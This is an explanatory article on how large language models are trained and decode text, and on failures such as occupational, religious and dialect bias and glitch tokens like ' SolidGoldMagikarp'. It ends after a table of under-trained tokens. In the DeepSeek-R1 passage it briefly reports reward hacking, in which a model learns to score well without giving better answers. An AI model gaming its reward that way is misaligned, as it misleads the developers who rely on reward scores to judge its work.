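# Why large language models fail or misbehave: explanations from how they are trained and how they generate text

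## How a language model is trained and how it writes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every chunk of text that could come next. A much simpler program then picks one chunk, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such models.

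The same models that write working software also produce prejudiced descriptions of people, state invented facts, repeat a phrase endlessly or occasionally produce gibberish. People often explain all of these failures by saying that the model only predicts the next token (the usual name for one of those chunks) from the statistics of its training text. This description is roughly accurate, at least for the early models, but it applies equally to correct and wrong answers. Explaining a particular failure requires knowing the parts of the process and identifying which of them is involved.

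### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

Before a language model processes the prompt "The dog chased the", a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. This prompt probably becomes four tokens, one per word. Most current models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted so that translation systems could handle words missing from their word lists. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new symbol and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. In a sample full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", it might merge "l" and "o" first, and then "lo" and "w". Common words end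 up as single tokens and rare ones as several pieces. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

After this step the network has only numbers to work with, not letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason why, until recently, models could not count the r's in "strawberry". That is plausible, but Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the information is not lost. Every token has a fixed spelling, so a model could in principle store the number of r's in each token and add them up. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has learned to do this.

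Next, the model replaces each token number with a vector, a long list of numbers set during training. In GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), each vector has 12,288 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most large language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Each transformer layer does two things.

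The first is attention, by which each position draws information from earlier positions. From the vector at every position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products (multiply matching entries, then add up), turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

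$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the dot products from growing so large that training stalls. A mask gives every later position a weight of zero. At the final "the" of the prompt, attention might put a lot of weight on "dog" and "chased", so that the vector there represents something like "a thing that dogs chase next". Real layers seldom work this neatly. Each layer runs many attention operations in parallel, 96 of them in GPT-3.

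The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original version replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. Both parts add their result to the existing vector. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each containing both parts.

At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

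$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, set to 1 for now. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy case that fits the dog example, with a three-word vocabulary and invented scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

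### Choosing a token

The network's work on this step ends with the list of probabilities. Something else has to pick a token, and the rule for doing so is the decoding method. The same three scores lead to quite different behaviour under different rules:

| Token | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 with top-p of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
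| cat | 1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| ball | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program instead always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1 it draws at random from the model's own probabilities, so about one time in ten it writes that the dog chases a car. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution.

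*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. The method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p$ at 0.9, "cat" and "ball" together reach 0.901, so "car" drops out. With $p$ at 0.6, "cat" alone would be enough, so the result would match greedy decoding.

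Cutting off "car" matters more with a real vocabulary than with three words, because tens of thousands of poor candidates each get a tiny probability, and these add up. If 49,000 bad tokens each have a one-in-a-million chance of being picked, the chance of picking one of them is nearly 5% at every step, and a 200-token passage will almost certainly contain at least one. An older remedy, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of candidates. Holtzman and colleagues object that no fixed number suits every context, because hundreds of words would do after some phrases and only one or two after others.

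Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but this doesn't always produce the most probable text overall, because a likely first word can lead only to unlikely continuations. Beam search comes closer to the most probable text by keeping several partial texts at once.

Whichever rule is used to choose the token, the program appends it to the text and the model runs again on "The dog chased the cat". This process, called autoregressive generation, continues until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. As Krishnamurthy remarks, the user's prompt has no special status once generation starts and is just the first part of the sequence. The model's own output therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If the program happens to draw "car" instead of "cat", the model computes the next probabilities for a text about a dog chasing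 a car, and the story may still continue sensibly.

### Pre-training

The parameters, the numbers inside all those matrices, start out random. Pre-training sets them using a very large text collection. It relies on an identity from probability theory, which breaks the probability of a whole text $x$ into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

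This holds exactly for any text. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one of the possible ways to split the product up, and whether that order itself causes failures is a separate dispute. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the real texts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, or next-token loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

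If the training text continues "The dog chased the" with "cat", the toy model's loss at that point is $-\log 0.66$, or about 0.42. If it continues with "car", the loss is 2.31. An optimisation algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

Averaged over enough text, a model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. The formula has no term for truth, so a prejudice or a popular mistake that is frequent in the data should also be probable in the model. Brown and colleagues made the related complaint that GPT-3's objective "weights every token equally". A misplaced comma and a wrong dose of medicine add the same loss if the model gave the correct token the same probability in both cases.

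The formula does not specify how a network reduces its loss. The network may have memorised the answer to a sum or learned something closer to arithmetic, and "predicts the next token" describes both. Boman notes that his own step-by-step account of generation also cannot be used to determine which strategy a model uses without measurements and interventions.

During pre-training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens in the training text, whatever it would have predicted itself. This practice, known as teacher forcing, comes up in several explanations of failure. If the toy model strongly favours "car" where the text has "cat", its loss increases, but the next prediction still follows "cat". As *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains, masking later positions then lets the computer evaluate all the predictions in a training sequence in parallel, which is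 a large part of why training at this scale is feasible. In use, however, there is no true text, so the model has to continue from its own earlier choices, including any bad ones. *Thinking into the Future* describes this as a discrepancy between training and use. The discrepancy is certainly real, but it is harder to say how much trouble it causes in practice.

### From GPT-3 to assistants and reasoning models

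GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was a base model, meaning that it had only been pre-trained. It had 175 billion parameters, could take in 2,048 tokens at a time and trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training examples came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and 22% from pages that people had linked to. The rest came from English Wikipedia and two collections of books. OpenAI deliberately drew more often on the sources it considered better, so during training the model went through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of the Common Crawl text.

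A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce another question, since on many web pages one question follows another. Users of GPT-3 worked around this by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

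Their solution, InstructGPT, set the pattern for later assistants. They first trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with answers that show the desired behaviour (supervised fine-tuning). Next, hired labellers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that answers with high reward become more probable. In this kind of training a penalty usually keeps the model close to where it started:

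$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL term measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture, so the gap came from post-training.

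Reasoning models go through another kind of post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early example in detail. The team started with a base model and had it write 16 attempts at each of a set of problems with checkable answers. They rewarded attempts that ended in the right answer and kept to a set format, with the working before the answer. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more probable. The model had no human-written solutions to copy, yet its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its working grew steadily longer. When such a model "thinks", it generates text by the same mechanism as before, writing ordinary tokens that join the context and affect later tokens.

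This first version also mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. For the released model, the team added example conversations, a reward for keeping to one language, and a second round of reinforcement learning. That round partly used reward models for human preferences. The team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without giving better answers.

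The line between a base model and an assistant is also less clear than it was in 2020. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and code for every stage of a modern model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3, but its main pre-training run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many as GPT-3's. The team then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A third stage taught the model to handle texts of up to 65,000 tokens. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning came only after that, and took about 9 days against 47 for everything before. So a recent "base model" may already have learned a good deal about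 being an assistant, and findings about GPT-3 do not automatically carry over to it.

### Where a failure can enter

Between the raw text and the words on the user's screen there are six places where things can go wrong:

- The training data. It sets the frequencies that pre-training tries to match, and a subject that hardly appears in it leaves the model with little to go on.
- The tokeniser, which decides what units the network handles at all. Its designers normally fix it before pre-training begins.
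- The training objective and its optimisation: what the loss rewards, what it ignores, and how far the optimiser actually got in reducing it. Teacher forcing belongs here.
- Post-training, where examples or rewards can teach more than their designers had in mind.
- Decoding. The same probabilities can give dull text, lively text or nonsense, depending on a couple of settings.
- The serving software, meaning the programs and hardware settings that run a finished model for its users. To save work it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, and it may round numbers more coarsely than the training software did. An error here can ruin the output of a perfectly sound model.

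The boundaries are somewhat artificial. For example, DeepSeek's engineers had to lower the sampling temperature during their second round of reinforcement learning because higher values gave incoherent text, so a decoding setting became part of post-training. A change at one place can also fix a failure that began at another, so a successful fix does not prove where the failure began. But the list is enough to turn "it only predicts the next token" into something testable, because for any failure one can ask which item on the list made the difference and what evidence shows that it did.

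## Biased completions from GPT-3

OpenAI researchers published the first bias tests of GPT-3 in the paper that introduced the model. Brown and colleagues gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities that a male word ("man", "male") or a female word would come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. They were much more likely for legislators, bankers and sheriffs, while female words were more likely for midwives, nurses and receptionists. The logarithm of the female-to-male ratio averaged −1.11, so (assuming a natural logarithm) a male word was about three times as likely as a female one for a typical occupation. When the openings described the person as competent, as in "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, which makes a male word more than eight times as likely. Using "incompetent" instead gave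 almost the same average as using no adjective.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for racial and religious bias by counting words in text it generated. They generated 800 continuations of each prompt, such as "The Asian man was very", and rated the words that appeared unusually often with each racial category from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). "Asian" scored highest in three of the seven model sizes, and "Black" scored lowest in five. In the texts about religions, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with the other five belief systems. They caution that their prompts explicitly asked for text about race, and that a passage on slavery will score as negative regardless of the attitude it expresses.

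For *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted 66 completions as violent because they contained a term from a list that included "shooting", "bomb" and "kill". With "Christians" in the prompt, the rate was 13–15%. *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021), an article about the same work from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives rates of 20% for Christians and Sikhs, and below 10% for Jews, Buddhists and atheists. With either figure for Christians, the gap to 66% is far too large to be chance. In a second test, GPT-3 completed "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. The corresponding stereotype for "Jewish", which was "money", came up 5% of the time.

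Abid and colleagues also tried putting a short compliment first, as in "Muslims are hard-working. Two Muslims walked into a". Across 50 positive adjectives and 500 prompts, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. With the six best adjectives and 120 new prompts, it fell to 20%, still above the rate for Christians. "Calm" had very little effect, while "luxurious" was one of the most effective adjectives. The completions after "luxurious" tended to be about money, including one in which the two men rob a bank, so the adjective seems to have changed the subject of the story more than how the model portrays Muslims.

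The keyword count is crude. Its list includes "shot", so it would apparently count one published completion as violent because two men order "two shots of vodka". In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), people read the violent completions of a later model, and in 27% of them the characters from the prompt weren't the perpetrators. So the true figure for GPT-3 may be well below 66%. But Abid and colleagues used the same list for every religion, so the errors would have to differ greatly between religions to account for a gap of 50 points.

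### The explanation from web text

The usual explanation starts with the training data. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known case for it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by how they combine in its training text, without reference to meaning. They argued that web text is unrepresentative however much of it is collected, because young people and people in rich countries write more of it, and harassment drives others off the sites it is collected from. Filtering can make things worse, since a filter that drops every page containing certain sexual words also drops pages where gay people write about their own lives.

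Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, point out that a biased source may never call Muslims violent but may report violence more often when Muslims are involved. A model that learns which words go together would still learn to associate Muslims with violence.

Training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If the gendered word that follows a mention of a detective is male three times in four, a model that assigns 0.75 to male has an average loss of 0.56 on those words, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns 0.5 to each gender. Sampling from the first model at temperature 1 will then produce a male detective three times in four.

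This account fits the experiment by Abid and colleagues quite well. GPT-3 was a base model, so post-training can't have introduced the association. They also sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off, so decoding didn't contribute to it either.

The prompt affected the rate of violent completions. "Walked into a" is the opening of a joke or a news report, both of which need something to happen, so the 66% rate applies only to that wording. But the completions were still violent when the two Muslims walked into "a mosque to worship peacefully", and the association also appeared in the analogy test, which had no story. The model therefore does associate Muslims with violence, but no single percentage measures how strongly.

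### Comparing models with their training text

If the explanation is right, a model's bias should track the frequencies in its corpus and be about as large as the bias there. OpenAI never released GPT-3's training text, so researchers have checked this on open models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the training corpus of the open model OLMo 7B. They counted how often male and female words shared a sentence with the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the model write 50 continuations for each combination of occupation, prompt and decoding setting. The prompts, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", contained no gendered words.

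The base model's output correlated strongly with the corpus but was more lopsided. On average, an occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even gender split in the corpus and 35 points away in the model's text. Women's share was lower in the model's text than in the corpus in nearly every sector, by 16 points in farming, fishing and forestry. Researchers call this bias amplification. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models built for experiments, describes it as one of the best-established findings about bias in deep learning.

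Some of the gap could come from how Thaler and colleagues measured it. They counted gendered words in the corpus, but for the model's output they kept only texts whose gendered words all had the same gender. That rule exaggerates any majority. If each text contained three gendered words, and each word were independently male with probability 0.75, then 96% of the texts kept would be male. Real texts are mostly about one character, so the distortion is surely smaller than in this example.

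*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) used the same automated measure to compare GPT-2's training data with text sampled from GPT-2 without a prompt, and found no bias amplification. The generated text was marginally less gender-biased than the data, although the model's internal representations were more biased. For image generators, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines confounding factors behind apparent amplification, including mismatches between what a model was trained on and what it is tested on. It is therefore still unclear whether language models reliably exaggerate the bias in their data, though there is much better evidence that they roughly follow it.

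Decoding may exaggerate a model's gender lean. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 should turn a 75% male lean into about 83%, and greedy decoding would turn it into 100%. Thaler and colleagues compared four settings, including a temperature of 0.7, top-k and top-p. Decoding and prompt type together explained under 3% of the variation in women's share, so neither is the main source of the differences between plumbers and nurses. Decoding could still have an effect, because a shift of several points for every occupation would be small next to those differences, and they didn't test greedy decoding.

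Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made a similar comparison for political opinions. They sampled documents from the training sets of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and used other language models to label them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios from 1.7 to 6.3, though only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way. The team then collected thousands of each model's responses to policy statements and compared the stances on eight issues.

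The correlation averaged 0.88 across the models and their datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. Each correlation rests on eight points, and the four pre-training collections correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would presumably match another developer's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't establish a cause.

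### Changing the data and training again

Researchers can test whether the training text causes the bias by changing the text and seeing whether the bias changes. The Pythia team could do this because they had kept the exact order of the training data. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 7% of pre-training on the same data, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test where the model picks the pronoun that goes with an occupation, the retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model came to favor the pronoun that went against the stereotype.

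Since everything else stayed the same, the pronouns caused the change. But the treatment was extreme because it removed "he" instead of balancing it with "she". It shows that 21 billion tokens late in training can move a model away from a stereotype, which is slightly different from showing how the model learned the stereotype.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested how training text affects bias by changing the whole pre-training corpus of a small model. For every sentence with a gendered term, the researchers added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Bias grew steadily during training in the ordinary model, but the balanced text prevented this. Bias fell only slightly in a control model trained with the same number of duplicated random sentences, so the extra text alone can't explain the result. Runs with different random seeds gave consistent results.

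Such repeats are worth the effort. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies cognitive biases such as the certainty effect, fine-tunes the same model several times to measure how much its bias scores vary by chance. It then requires differences between the models it compares to exceed this variation.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied how training text affects a model's political leaning. They continued the pre-training of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, using six collections of text: left, centre and right, each from news sites and from Reddit. They had filtered out hateful posts, so this was ordinary partisan writing. They measured the models' leanings with 62 statements from a political questionnaire that has scales from −10 to 10. Left-wing text generally moved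 the models left, and right-wing text moved them right.

The most striking shift came from further training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit text, which moved its score on the social scale from 2.97 to −3.03, or from mildly conservative to mildly liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news text by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suspect that the additional text was too little, or the additional training too short, to overwrite what the models had already learned.

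Editing selected training documents has given less decisive results. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a general method of picking the test questions where the model shows the behaviour, finding training documents that seem relevant, editing them, and retraining the model over that stretch of training. For gender bias, they swapped the pronouns in documents that mention the professions in the test. They conclude that existing methods of finding relevant documents don't fully explain a model's biases. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that cleaned-up training data changed how models behaved, but by very different amounts on different benchmarks.

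These results may mean that a stereotype about nurses draws on far more text than the sentences containing "nurse" and "she". It could also depend on names, descriptions of similar jobs, or stories where the occupation and the pronoun are pages apart. Noisy benchmarks could also explain the results, and it is hard to tell from them which explanation is right.

I think the evidence that training text causes gender bias in base models is strong, and the evidence that it causes political leaning is fairly strong. The evidence that it caused GPT-3's bias against Muslims is indirect. Outsiders can't rerun GPT-3's training, and the experiments above concern gender and politics, so the case depends on assuming that religion works the same way, which seems very likely.

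### Tracing an output back to documents

Retraining is expensive, and it answers a question about a whole class of documents. People often want to know which documents produced one particular sentence. Influence functions are a way to estimate this without retraining. For a training example $z$ and an output $z'$, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

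Here $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian matrix, which describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. The score is high when training on $z$ would also make $z'$ more probable. It approximates how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if the model were retrained without $z$.

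The approximation is unreliable for language models because it assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. $H$ is also far too large to invert, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. Even a good approximation would be poorly suited to explaining bias, because it measures the effect of removing a single document. If millions of documents each contribute a little to a stereotype, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they cause it.

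*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three versions of influence functions against actual retraining, using training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without sentences that had a chosen property, such as reflexive pronouns like "himself". If only the first model handled such sentences correctly, it must have learned this from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should give them high scores. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property. For "Two Muslims walked into a", a document could therefore rank highly because somebody in it walks into a bar.

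*OLMoTrace* (2025) searches the complete training data of the OLMo models for word sequences from a given answer and shows the documents that contain them, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written anything different without those documents, because a common phrase may appear in thousands of others.

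The absence of a match also proves little, because a model can learn an association from many texts and express it in words that none of them contains. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to OLMo 2's moral judgments and found little verbatim overlap. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains part of that difference.

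Abid and colleagues argued that GPT-3 wasn't just reproducing headlines, because the weapons and settings in its stories varied so much. That is probably right for most of the completions, but one that Stanford HAI quotes, about opening fire at a "Texas cartoon contest", closely resembles a 2015 attack in Garland, Texas. Without access to the training text, outsiders can't tell how much of the 66% was recall.

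### Bias after post-training

Post-training nearly eliminated violent completions of the original prompt. In the 2022 replication, about 3% of the completions about Muslims were violent, and none of those about Christians or Hindus were, when the prompt was given to InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human ratings. Hemmatian and colleagues then replaced the word "Muslims" with names made by combining common Muslim first and last names, and did the same for other religions. Violent completions became several times more frequent, and were most frequent for the Muslim names.

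The later ChatGPT had about the same rate as InstructGPT with names. With the explicit label, its rate was much higher than InstructGPT's but still below GPT-3's. The human ratings seem to have mainly lowered InstructGPT's rate for prompts that name a religion, and some of that improvement seems to have been lost in later development.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found a similar split for race in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models statements in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the speaker was like. The models associated African American English with strongly negative traits, even when they described Black people fairly positively if asked directly. Training on human feedback had widened this gap by improving the overt answers while leaving the covert associations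 unchanged.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (March 2026), a smaller test, still finds the effect. The models chose words like "lazy" and "stupid" more often for African American English. The effect was clearest in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, neither of which was a leading model by then.

Post-training can also overcorrect a bias. In Thaler and colleagues' comparison, the base version of OLMo 7B associated most occupations with men, but the final chat version associated most with women. The model can't have simply matched the frequencies in its data, because the fine-tuning examples were 61% male and even the answers favoured in preference training leaned male. The rejected answers leaned more heavily male, and Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned from this difference. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They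 also had to use questions for the chat models and unfinished sentences for the base model, which may account for some of the change. The old pattern was still visible in the chat model, as the shift towards women was much smaller for construction and repair jobs than for engineering or science.

Work on newer models suggests that the problem is less visible but persists. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning for instruction following perpetuates bias on public benchmarks. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), telling GPT and Qwen models not to discriminate reduced race and gender bias, but sometimes turned a consistent preference for a group into one against it. These instructions also moved the models' answers further from those they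 gave when the prompt omitted race and gender.

How biased a current model appears depends heavily on the test. *Lost in Translation* (2026) scored ten models on whether they prefer stereotyped continuations and got averages between 0.521 and 0.552 in English, where 0.5 would presumably mean no preference. A preamble stating that common stereotypes are true raised the scores by only 0.013. *StereoTales* (2026) had models write open-ended text in several languages, which is closer to what Abid and colleagues did, and found harmful stereotypes across all kinds of models and providers. The stereotypes that appeared depended partly on the language of the prompt.

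## Single words that derail a model

GPT-3's biases probably came from a vast number of documents, which makes them hard to trace. Two well-studied failures are much narrower. In each, a single word makes a model erratic, and researchers have traced the problem to one vector or a couple of neurons. In one, the model can't repeat certain odd strings even once. In the other, it drifts into unrelated text after an ordinary word occurs hundreds of times in a row.

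### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the odd strings while grouping the token vectors of GPT models by similarity. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same few kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start is part of the token.) Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 vectors. When asked to repeat the strings, ChatGPT replied "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".

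An instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave even stranger answers. Some were evasive, such as "I can't hear you", others contained a different word, and a few were insulting. The model replied "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot", and "You are a banana" when asked to repeat " guiActiveUn". Some prompts produced different answers on different runs even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several next tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

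They then asked GPT-3 to repeat each token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat most of those, which left 374 that neither model could repeat. About 241 of these were fragments of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed, for example by turning "bsite" into "website". The other 133 or so were stranger and are now known as glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation". The vocabulary came from web text, but OpenAI trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Many of the strings look like remnants of online shop software, Reddit threads and game logs, which may be missing from that collection. The model would then have tokens for strings that hardly ever appeared in its training data.

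### How a token goes untrained

Developers usually build the tokeniser from a separate, smaller sample of text, and a single document in that sample can be enough to give a string its own token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced some tokens of StarCoder2, a coding model, to their source documents, which was possible because the model's developers had published the tokeniser's training text. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeats garbled Latin filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Some tokens for Swiss German dialect words came from one file of Wordle solutions.

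A token can also be rare even when its string is common. Byte-pair encoding merges shorter tokens into longer ones but keeps the shorter ones in its vocabulary. For example, it merges " TheNitrome" into " TheNitromeFan", and the tokeniser then uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs. The shorter token therefore almost never appears in the model's training data.

A token normally has an input vector for reading it and an output vector for writing it. The next-token loss changes the input vector only when the token appears in the training text. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. The input vector of a token that never appears there therefore stays near its random starting point or shrinks to almost zero. If a user later types the token's string, the network receives a vector that carries no information about it.

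The output vector $w_i$ produces the token's score when the model chooses what to write. At each position in the training text, the loss changes with it as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the network's final vector at that position, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, so every training step pushes $w_i$ a little further away from $h$. The model learns to give the token a very low score in any context.

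To repeat a glitch token, the model therefore has to read an untrained input vector and then output a token it has learned never to produce. Some models use the same vector for input and output, which changes the details. This explains why GPT-3 couldn't repeat the strings, but not why it answered with an insult instead of, say, a random noun.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this account into a detection method. For models with separate input vectors, they rank tokens by the length of that vector and treat the shortest as suspects. For models that share one vector, they use the fact that all unused tokens get nearly the same pushes during training and so end up pointing in a similar direction. They average the output vectors of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector $u$, and measure how far each token's direction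 is from it:

$$C_i=1-\frac{w_i\cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

A value near zero suggests an under-trained token. The most suspicious 2% of tokens are then tested with prompts that would make the model very likely to repeat a normal token. A token is confirmed as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

For OLMo, this method could be compared with real counts of how often each token appeared in training. The vectors tracked those counts from the rarest tokens to the most common. Testing the whole vocabulary found 191 problem tokens, and 175 of them were in the 2% that the vectors ranked as most suspect.

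The results for other models make a useful comparison, because developers often reuse each other's tokenisers:

| Model | Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 50,400 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 50,295 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from the model's own training data | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 50,280 | 178 |
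| Llama 3 8B | extension of GPT-4's | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | extension of GPT-4's | 151,646 | 2,450 |

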